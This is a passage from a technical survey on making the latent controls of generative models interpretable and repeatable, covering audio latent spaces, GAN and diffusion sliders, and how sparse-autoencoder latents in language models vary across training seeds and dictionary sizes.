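In *NEBULA*, Horta Valenzuela and Tomás (2025) similarly report that the first few coordinates, often fewer than four, consistently follow broad qualities such as brightness or loudness, while later ones mix several features. To address this, they run a second PCA on the codes of sounds that the musician has selected. They prefer PCA to t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for drawing maps of data, partly because those methods depend on random choices, while PCA gives the same result every time.

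They tested the method on ten minutes of harsh noise and music for the ondes Martenot, an early electronic instrument, encoded with four-coordinate models. The first new axis had a correlation of 0.78 with brightness. Three axes held 79.4 per cent of the variance, only slightly more than the 75 per cent that any three of four equally varying axes would hold. The consistency they value lasts only as long as the model and the selected sounds stay the same. Adding recordings can rotate the axes, and a retrained model produces different codes.

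### Teaching a model the player's gestures

A musician can avoid depending on individual coordinates by choosing gestures first and letting a program learn what they should do. Vigliensoni and Fiebrink, in *Steering latent audio models through interactive machine learning*, start from the problem that the axes of a latent space need not match musical labels and may vary from model to model. Their method has four steps:

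1. Explore the latent space until an interesting sound appears, and describe it, for instance as "bright and loud".
2. Choose a position on the controller that should produce this sound, keeping similar sounds close together.
3. Repeat until there are enough pairs of positions and codes.
4. Train a small neural network for each coordinate to calculate its value from the controller position.

Moving between the chosen positions then changes the sound continuously. Vigliensoni and Fiebrink used controllers with 2 to 15 inputs and RAVE models with 4 to 64 coordinates. Using a separate network for each coordinate keeps every task simple, and a few dozen examples were usually enough. They even retrained the map during performances. Horta Valenzuela and Tomás, however, say that the approach needs many training pairs. This disagreement may come from different expectations, since Vigliensoni and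 Fiebrink say their maps did not always match their intentions and found the mismatches inspiring. They handled unexpected loud sounds with a limiter and rehearsal.

A learned map still only works with one model, because the codes in its examples produce different sounds after retraining. The musician can keep the labels and controller positions but has to repeat a few dozen searches by ear, for example by finding a "bright and loud" sound in the new model and assigning it to the old position.

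In *Latent Terrain*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the method in a way that could remove the searching. They use whole recordings as examples instead of single codes. The musician draws a path on a tablet and assigns a recording to it. The encoder turns the recording into a sequence of codes, and a small network learns which code belongs to each point of the path. Training takes about a minute. If the model changed, the new encoder could process the same recordings, and the musician could keep the drawn paths. The researchers used the method with four autoencoders, but they did not test whether a player could transfer a learned piece from one to another.

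The work of Zheng and colleagues also shows a conflict between rich sound and repeatable gestures. Codes for real recordings change quickly, and an ordinary small network smooths these changes out, which makes the music dull. They therefore convert each position on the tablet into sine and cosine waves of many frequencies before passing it to the network. For RAVE codes of drum sounds, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 24. But it also makes the map steeper, so a small slip of the hand can produce a very different sound. The researchers let the musician adjust the steepness with a single setting.

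### Designing for repeatable playing

Some musicians don't aim for exact repetition, though a surprise is more useful if they can find it again. The four artists who worked with Zheng and colleagues repeatedly described unpredictability as something to compose with. *Exploring gestural affordances in audio latent space navigation* (2025), a workshop study in which 18 musicians drew scores for a RAVE model on a tablet, used a balance between surprise and repetition as a design principle.

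Stefani, Dal Rì and Turchet (2026), in *Probing Latent Space Interactions with Real-time Generative Audio Models*, built a controller to study this balance. It is a touch surface mounted on springs, so a finger can slide sideways, slide up and down, and press inward. For a RAVE model with four coordinates, these movements directly control the first three. The researchers regard the coordinates as having no musical meaning, so they do not label them. Instead, lights under the surface show which regions the player has visited recently and most often. The lights fade with time, and a player can follow their trail back to a good sound.

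The trail records only positions on the controller, so it would lead to different sounds on a retrained model. For a second model, trained with instrument labels to separate horn, accordion, violin and bass clarinet, the device's lights instead mark each instrument's region in its own colour. Retraining might move these regions, but the program could recalculate and redraw them because the labels are attached to the recordings.

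Stacco's players use pencil and paper for the same purpose. Nicola Privato told Bela that a workshop participant had drawn a clear score on the board and that others could reproduce it. For the concerto, Laidlow and colleagues marked where particular sounds were directly on the instrument, much as beginners on string instruments chalk notes on the fingerboard. But a mark on Stacco is correct only for one trained model, whereas a mark on a violin stays correct when the player fits new strings tuned to the same notes.

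## Image and shape generators with codes and directions used as sliders

An engineer can compare two RAVE models by encoding the same recordings with both. Many image generators don't allow this, because they have no encoder. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The two networks train against each other:

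$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by distinguishing real images $x$ from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by making images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator never has to reconstruct a particular image, so training compares only the distribution of generated images with that of real images.

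If $z$ comes from a standard Gaussian, rotating it leaves the GAN's training objective unchanged, and a GAN lacks the independent noise that can make some axes preferable to others in a VAE. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, therefore regard the raw coordinates of $z$ as equivalent to random directions. A slider attached to one coordinate will usually change several features of the output at once.

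### Codes that a network can read back from the image

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, tried to give some coordinates a meaning during training. They split the generator's input into ordinary noise $z$ and a short code $c$, and added a network $Q$ that tries to work out $c$ from the finished image. The generator and $Q$ share a reward for success:

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big] + H(c)\Big).$$

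Here $V$ is the ordinary GAN objective, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code, which is constant. The bracket is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and image. For a code with ten equally likely values, this bound cannot exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and InfoGAN reached that limit quickly on handwritten digits. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with the same kind of $Q$, the images carried little information about the code.

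InfoGAN's digit model had one code with ten values, two continuous codes between −1 and 1, and 62 noise numbers. The ten values mostly corresponded to the ten digits. Once the researchers had matched each value to a digit, the code classified real digits with an error rate of 5 per cent. One continuous code tilted the digit and the other changed its width, even when set to −2 and 2, outside the training range. The generator also adjusted stroke thickness to keep the digits natural, so the width code did not control width alone.

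The extra reward ensures that a code has a visible effect, but not that a person can name that effect. If each continuous code changed both tilt and width, $Q$ could still recover both codes from the image and the mutual information would be the same, so the non-identifiability theorem still applies. However, Chen and colleagues modelled the errors in $Q$'s estimates of the continuous codes as independent, which may favour some axes much as a VAE's noise does.

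In InfoGAN's experiment on rendered chairs, a code's meaning changed with the training settings. The model had only one continuous code, which followed the chair's rotation when the weight on that code was 10 and the chair's width when it was 0.05. The weight on the other codes also changed, from 1 to 2. For both the chairs and a set of rendered faces, the paper shows the run out of five that most resembled earlier results from labelled data, so the pictures show what InfoGAN can learn but not how often a new run learns it.

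### Principal directions in a trained generator

Härkönen and colleagues left training alone and looked for useful directions in finished models. Their main example is StyleGAN, a family of GANs in which a small network first converts $z$ into another list of 512 numbers, $w$, which then controls every layer of the generator. The distribution of $w$ is not the same in all directions, so PCA can find axes in it. The method has four steps:

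1. Draw a million random values of $z$ and convert each one to $w$.
2. Run PCA on the results, which takes about two minutes on a desktop computer.
3. Give each principal axis a slider, so that an image with code $w$ becomes one with code $w + Vx$, where the columns of $V$ are the axes and $x$ holds the slider values.
4. Move the sliders, look at the images, and name the useful ones.

To compare these axes with random ones, the researchers fixed the first eight principal coordinates of a cat model and randomised the other 504. The cats kept roughly the same pose while their appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions had no such effect.

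Some principal axes still mix features. In the face model, the second axis changes both head rotation and apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers rotates the head with less change in apparent gender, because early layers control the overall arrangement of the image and later layers control its colours and details. Many GANSpace sliders therefore combine a direction with a range of layers, and a person has to find both.

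Other side effects come from the training photographs. Making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opens its mouth. A slider's effect can also depend on the starting image. For example, one slider adds wrinkles to adults but hardly changes a child. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, Härkönen and colleagues note that making the image bluer can mean winter for one kind and night for another. The data also limit which sliders PCA can find. In the face model, no axis moves the face sideways, because the training photographs were all centred.

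### Directions from labelled examples

A designer who already knows what a slider should do can start from examples. Druc, Balu and colleagues (2022) did this with a plain autoencoder for cars in *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*. Their dataset had 1,165 car shapes, each described by 6,146 points in space, and the autoencoder's code had eight coordinates. As examples, they collected nine sports cars and nine sedans, and generated 30 boxes and 30 ellipsoids to represent "boxy" and "curvy".

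To make a slider, they encode two groups of examples and train a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the latent space, and the direction at right angles to it, $\hat w$, is the concept vector. A car with code $z$ becomes sportier or boxier when the designer decodes

$$z' = z + \varepsilon\,\hat w,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the slider value. The designer can add several concept vectors at once, for example to make a car both sportier and boxier.

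The direction depends on the comparison group as well as on the concept. Moving from sedans towards sports cars gave larger cars with a wider base than moving from a random selection towards sports cars. In a test on ellipsoids with a bump, the researchers wanted to change only the bump's height. When the ellipsoids' proportions also varied, they had to compare high bumps with low bumps instead of with random shapes. A good comparison group differs from the examples in the intended property and as little else as possible.

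The number of examples used to fit a direction also matters. If 18 scattered points in eight dimensions are split into two groups at random, a flat boundary can separate the groups perfectly half the time. A clean split between nine sports cars and nine sedans would therefore be weak evidence that the model has a "sporty" direction, and many different boundaries might fit equally well. When Druc and colleagues refitted the classifier for sports cars against random cars, the highest-scoring cars on the new direction matched the concept better. The autoencoder had not changed, so a direction can vary between fits even when its name stays the same.

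The researchers also checked their directions against physics. They trained a second network to predict a car's drag from its code, then counted how often a small step along each concept's direction raised the prediction. Boxiness raised predicted drag much more often than curviness did, as expected. The sports-to-sedan direction did not match their expectations, and they suggest that sedans may be more aerodynamic than they had thought or that the model represents the concept poorly.

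### Coordinates and directions after retraining

A coordinate is the number at one fixed position in the code, and training determines what it does. A direction can combine all the coordinates, and an engineer can choose or change it after training without altering the model.

| Control | Who names it, and when | Typical side effects | What to repeat after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN code | A person, after inspecting traversals | Details that the generator adjusts along with the main feature | Inspect every code and name it again |
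| GANSpace direction | A person, after inspecting traversals | Features that vary together in the training images | Run PCA, choose layers, inspect and name again |
| Concept vector | The person who picks the examples, before the fit | Anything else that differs between the two groups | Encode the same examples, refit and check |

Labelled examples are easier to reuse than a fitted direction, as the rectangles show. Suppose a designer has fitted a "wider" direction from wide and narrow rectangles of the same height, and the first model stores width and height separately. The direction is then (1, 0). In a retrained model whose code is rotated by 45 degrees, (1, 0) makes a rectangle both wider and taller. If the designer encodes the same labelled rectangles with the new model and refits the classifier, the direction becomes (0.71, −0.71), which again changes only the width. The designer may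 still have to adjust the slider's range, since the new latent space can have a different scale.

This procedure needs codes for the examples, which an autoencoder supplies directly. For a GAN, someone has to label newly generated images, whose codes are known, or search for codes that reproduce the existing examples. Druc and colleagues refitted only the classifier, so they did not test whether a concept vector keeps its effect in a new autoencoder.

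Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) tested in *StyleAlign* whether single coordinates recur across GANs. They used StyleGAN2's style channels, the values calculated from $w$ that adjust individual features in each layer. They called a channel localised if its strongest effect fell on the same part of the face, such as the mouth or hair, in more than 75 per cent of sampled images. One face model had 260 such channels. They then looked at the channels with the same index in other models.

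| Second model | Channels that still affect the same part, out of 260 |
|---|---|
| First model, trained further on portraits | 96 |
| First model, trained further on dogs and then on faces again | 117 |
| New model, trained on the same faces from a new random start | 5 |

Further training largely preserved the part of the network that produces $w$ and the channels, which helps explain the first result. Directions for pose, age and gender also kept their effects in the portrait model. When a model was instead trained from a new random start, 22 channel numbers had localised effects in both the original and the new model, but only five affected the same part of the face, compared with the three or four expected from random matching. A saved list of channel numbers would therefore be useless in the new model.

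Wu and colleagues compared only channels with the same number, so the new model could still have a channel for smiling under another number. Their test is lenient in one respect, because two channels that both affect the mouth could control different things, such as a smile and lipstick.

### How many sliders people can handle

Even with a fixed model, people can use only a limited number of directions. In the online study *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), 138 people used unlabelled sliders to turn one generated face into another. The sliders controlled the first GANSpace axes of a StyleGAN2 face model. Each person had tasks with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, once with plain sliders and once with "filmstrip" sliders, which showed five preview images along their length. Participants had no time limit and could skip tasks.

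With plain sliders, each additional slider raised the number of actions by an estimated 19 per cent and the number of switches between sliders by 27 per cent, and added about 23 seconds to a task. Each extra slider also made the final face less accurate, increasing its distance from the target, as measured by a face-recognition program, by about 0.04. Nine extra sliders would add 0.36, which is more than the average gap of 0.27 between tasks people skipped and tasks they marked as done.

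Previews made people's search more purposeful. An extra slider with previews raised the number of actions by only about 7 per cent, according to the same statistical model. But the researchers found no significant improvement in speed or final accuracy, perhaps because people needed time to look at the pictures. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35 per cent asked for labels.

Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders, and expect clearer dimensions to be easier to use. The study can't fully separate the effect of the number of sliders from that of their quality, because the fourth to tenth sliders controlled axes with less variance, whose effects may be harder to see. All participants also started with few sliders and moved to more, so practice or tiredness could have affected how hard they found the later tasks.

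*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces these global directions with local ones. It divides the latent space into overlapping neighbourhoods and runs PCA separately in each. In a collection of wild animal images, six local axes described the codes in a neighbourhood more accurately than eight global axes did. The user picks a neighbourhood from a map of thumbnails, then chooses from grids of images that vary along two local axes at a time.

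In a pilot study, 15 university students recreated six animal images with this interface and six with filmstrip sliders on global axes. Both interfaces offered eight dimensions. The recreations were about equally accurate, but the local method took more actions and more time. Participants found the map a good place to start and the sliders better for fine adjustments. They found both interfaces somewhat opaque, and some suggested adding labels. Li and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms global PCA, but only their geometric measurements support this. The two conditions differed in interface as well as directions, so the pilot can't show which caused the extra actions and time.

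Local directions would also be harder to name, because "rounder ears" might need a different axis in each neighbourhood. The program picks the centres of the neighbourhoods at random, so running it again could change the axes even without retraining the generator.

### Sliders for diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. The noise has far more dimensions than a GAN's code, and its individual numbers make poor sliders. Researchers instead attach sliders to the model's weights. A low-rank adapter (LoRA), unrelated to the adapters that translate codes between models, changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

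$$W_0 + sBA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are small trained matrices and $s$ is the slider value. At $s = 0$, the model is unchanged.

*Concept Sliders* (2023) can train such an adapter from pairs of images, one before and one after the desired change. The model learns to produce the "before" images when $s$ is negative and the "after" images when $s$ is positive. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes a text-based version that uses prompts for the two extremes instead. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) builds on the same idea to switch the lights in a scene on and off after training on very few pairs. As with concept vectors, a person chooses the meaning first and can reuse the examples with another model.

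Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, look for sliders without examples. Their program generates about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and describes each with CLIP, a separate network that represents the content of images and text. PCA on the CLIP features gives a list of directions. The program then trains one adapter for each direction $v_i$ by minimising

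$$1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i),$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that the adapter causes in an image's CLIP features. It can find 64 directions in under two hours on one graphics processor. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names the sliders from pairs of images. Its names are not always accurate. It called one slider for scientists "Black Lab Technician", although the pictures did not clearly distinguish a technician from a scientist.

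*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses SliderSpace rather than GANSpace because many GANSpace directions remain entangled. SliderSpace still has PCA's limits, since its directions are at right angles to each other in CLIP's feature space and need not match separate properties of the image. As in GANSpace, restricting where a slider acts can reduce side effects. Skipping the first denoising steps preserves the layout of the image but weakens the change.

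Gandikota and colleagues require sliders to work consistently across random seeds, but these seeds set the starting noise of each image, not the training of the model. They also show that sliders found for "person" work on "police", "athlete" and "dog". Both results concern one trained model. Gandikota and colleagues do not report whether a second search, with 5,000 new images, finds the same directions.

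In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained Concept Sliders on the diffusion model SDXL and used them without changes on four distilled versions of it, which other developers had trained to produce images in fewer steps. The table shows the percentage change in CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a description.

| Model | Age slider | Smile slider | Muscular slider | Lego slider |
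|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (original) | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 |
| DMD | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 |

Every slider kept its intended effect, so its name still fit, but its strength sometimes differed between versions. The smile slider changed the score more than twice as much in Turbo as in Lightning, so a saved setting could give a broad grin in one version and a faint smile in the other. The scores do not show whether side effects changed.

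All four versions descend from SDXL, so this test resembles StyleAlign's further training of an existing model rather than its training from a new random start. An independently trained diffusion model could use its weights quite differently, and an adapter cannot be loaded into a model whose weight matrices have different sizes. SliderSpace may offer a way around these problems because its directions are defined in CLIP, which stays the same when the image generator changes. An engineer could save a named CLIP direction and train a new adapter to follow it, provided the new generator can produce the same kind of variation.

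## Sparse autoencoders for language models trained from different seeds

The autoencoders used for wings, sounds and cars compress data into a short code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead turns its input into thousands of latents, with only a few active at a time. Researchers train SAEs on the internal activations of language models and label each latent, as a designer labels a slider.

### From activations to named latents

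A language model represents each token it reads (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. The small version of GPT-2 has 768 of them at each layer. One number is hard to label because it often responds to several unrelated topics. An SAE therefore rebuilds the whole list $x$ from a dictionary of $m$ directions:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, a_i .$$

Each dictionary entry $a_i$ is a vector as long as $x$, the latent $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that entry in the sum, and $b$ is a constant. The encoder calculates the amounts from $x$ and replaces negative ones with zero. In the simplest version, the ReLU SAE, training minimises

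$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x),$$

and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token, for example 64 out of 16,384.

To name a latent, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Often a language model writes the description, and a second model uses it to predict which other passages will activate the latent. The second model's success rate is called a detection score.

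A named latent can also serve as a control. To steer the language model towards a concept, an engineer adds the matching dictionary entry to the activations $r$ while the model writes. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, give the formula as

$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha\, a_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

### What sparsity settles and what it leaves open

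A linear autoencoder can rotate its code without raising its loss, but an SAE usually cannot. Suppose every rectangle in a file is either wider or taller than average, never both, and a TopK SAE may use only one latent at a time. With one latent for width and one for height, it can reconstruct every rectangle. If we rotate both latents' directions by 45 degrees, a rectangle that should be 8 mm wider than average comes out 4 mm wider and 4 mm taller, which is the closest reconstruction a single diagonal latent can give.

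Reversing a dictionary entry changes the output, because its latent cannot turn negative to compensate. Most SAEs also fix the length of every entry at 1, which sets the scale. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the order of the latents is still arbitrary.

In principle, sparsity can single out one dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem about sparse codes, which assumes that two different codes with at most $k$ active latents never produce the same output. Under this assumption, there is a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of latents, for which any two dictionaries that reconstruct every example perfectly must have the same entries, apart from order and scale. For 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, the set contains about $10^{133}$ examples, whereas Song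 and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for a real training run.

In Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the results depended heavily on the size of the dictionary. They matched entries in pairs and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. With 16 latents for 16 true entries, a TopK SAE recovered the true entries with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. With 160 latents for 80 true entries, the TopK SAE still recovered the true entries well (0.95), but separate runs agreed less with one another (0.77) because several latents could represent the same entry about equally well. With 80 latents for 800 true entries, agreement between runs fell to 0.60. They regard a dictionary that is too small as the realistic case, since language contains far more concepts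 than an SAE has latents.

Training can also fail to reach the best solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's loss.

### Thirty per cent or 0.80

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the dictionary entries. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

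Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap fell with a larger dictionary or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training.

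Many latents without a counterpart were still readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the second SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. Any single run therefore misses some readable latents that another run finds.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that suitable choices can make SAEs highly consistent, and that researchers should routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction error. Their measure is the average similarity over all matched pairs,

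$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\!\big(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right| ,$$

where $\pi$ assigns each entry of one dictionary a different partner in the other. For TopK SAEs it was 0.82 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, and 0.79 on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536.

The percentage of latents that recur can differ from the average similarity. If half the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and half 0.65, the average is 0.80, but only half the latents pass a threshold of 0.7.

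The average also ignores the encoder, which can matter even more. Jedryszek and Crook applied two rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. They found that 48 per cent of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7 when they compared only dictionary entries. Only 1.7 per cent were shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoders to agree.

The SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues used half as many latents on Pythia, and for each type of SAE they reported the setting with the highest consistency. For TopK on Pythia, this was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried. They also trained on far fewer tokens, which should have lowered their consistency figure.

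The average similarity between SAEs depends on their mix of common and rare latents. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, similarity averaged 0.51 for the 127 rarest latents, 0.84 for a middle group of about 10,000 that included most latents, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent.

### A disagreement about architecture

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) support Paulo and Belrose's finding in a much larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent, counted how many of the other runs had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of those runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5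 per cent. They then repeated the measurement for other types of SAE.

| Type of SAE | Average similarity on Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | Stable latents on GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.47 | 76–81% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 0.49 | 60–62% |
| BatchTopK ($k$ holds on average over a batch) | 0.77 | 52% |
| TopK | 0.82 | 50–62% |

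Dead latents, which almost never activate, probably explain part of the reversal. Song and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had many dead latents, which lower the average because they rarely match anything. On Gemma, the JumpReLU average rose to 0.74, so the ranking also depends on the language model.

The ReLU SAEs were more stable on GPT-2, but they captured 83 to 86 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK with $k = 64$. Choosing the most repeatable type may therefore give a less complete account of what the language model represents.

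### Which latents come back

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. More training reduced the unstable share only to a point, and it was still about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Descriptions of unstable latents mention substrings in 39 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent for stable latents, which more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broad topics. Removing stable latents also did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable latents to allow for their lower activity.

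A good description of a latent is weak evidence that the latent is stable across seeds. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still received descriptions with high detection scores, but few latents recurred across seeds.

The unstable latents rarely recur individually, but together they span much the same directions in every run, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to span the plane, so different sets of latents can describe it, and the set varies between runs. Within such a small region, an SAE has some of the same freedom as a dense code.

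Training many SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a counterpart in both other runs. They found that 64 per cent of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56 per cent at $k = 128$, but only 3 per cent at $k = 256$.

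The collapse at $k = 256$ fits the theory in one respect. The uniqueness condition requires every set of $2k$ entries to be linearly independent. Pythia-70M has 512 activations per layer, and any 513 vectors of that length are linearly dependent, so the condition cannot hold for $k$ above 256. Most latents in that SAE were also dead, but only about 16 per cent of the live ones were stable.

At $k = 64$, a simple classifier using six statistics from one run was given pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, and it identified the stable one 87 per cent of the time. With activation frequency alone, accuracy was only 61 per cent. The best single predictor, at 82 per cent, was crowding, which is the average similarity between a latent's entry and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded entries recurred more often than isolated ones, contrary to what Lim and colleagues had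 expected. A crowded entry might match a neighbour of its true counterpart by mistake, so they also compared when the matched latents activated. Matched pairs typically activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

The test was easier than real screening because Lim and colleagues left out latents that recurred in only one of the two other runs. Still, a classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked on GPT-2 (77 per cent) after they rescaled the statistics, so a user with only one SAE could roughly predict which labels are likely to recur in other runs.

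The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of latents strictly matched the large run after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. The reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, so stopping training when the reconstruction looked good would leave a dictionary that was still changing.

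### Latents that split in a larger dictionary

A different dictionary size can change which latents an SAE learns, even if every run is repeatable. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

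Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

Small dictionaries were incomplete. When the researchers added latents from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent one, those with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", which the smaller SAE had no latent for.

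Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because the sparsity penalty is lower when an SAE merges properties that a person would want to control separately. Suppose that a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. If the "blue" and "square" entries have length 1, are at right angles and each have an activation of 1, they add 2 to the sum of activations in the penalty. A single "blue square" entry of length 1 adds only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

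To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary entries of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the entries. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size is correct and advise choosing the size to suit the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting their stability across seeds.

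### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, make dictionaries more repeatable by restricting where the entries can lie. An ordinary SAE can place an entry anywhere, including far from any real activation. An archetypal SAE builds each entry as a weighted average of data points. In the practical version, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

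The rows of $C$ are 32,000 cluster centres that summarise the data. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a bounded correction that lets the entries move slightly away from the weighted averages. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed.

Fel and colleagues tested this on image models. On DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Both explained about 89 per cent of the variance.

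Some of this gain may have other causes. The published pseudocode initialises the dictionary as a copy of the first cluster centres, so if the runs shared one set of centres, they also started from the same dictionary. Ordinary SAEs start from different random dictionaries. The archetypal entries also resemble one another more closely (a coherence of 0.97, against 0.73 for TopK), which makes close matches more likely by chance. Having each run compute its own centres would make the comparison more convincing, as would testing on language models.

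Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler remedy, a penalty on large weights, on Pythia-70M. The strictly shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, but most latents died. In the SAE they used for steering, 1,699 of 16,384 remained live. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage, from about 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699). They suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have a similar effect.

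Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the dictionary entries from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the entries that recurred most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable latents. The method requires several complete training runs, and the further training made some of the chosen entries less repeatable.

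### Saved labels and steering settings

A label saved under a latent's number is useless after retraining with a new seed, because the new SAE has its latents in a different order. If a latent has a close match in the new dictionary, its label can usually be reused for that match. Song and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of matched latents on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs of latents with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Latents without a close match need new labels, and some old labels may no longer fit any single latent. Moving to a larger dictionary can also split a latent, so a user who had been monitoring one "base64" latent might have to monitor three.

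Steering settings are easier to preserve if the engineer saves the vector $a_i$ instead of the latent's number. A setting such as "latent 5,177, strength 5" will push the language model in an unrelated direction once the SAE changes. The steering formula needs only $a_i$ and the strength, and retraining the SAE does not alter the language model, so a saved vector will have the same effect as before.

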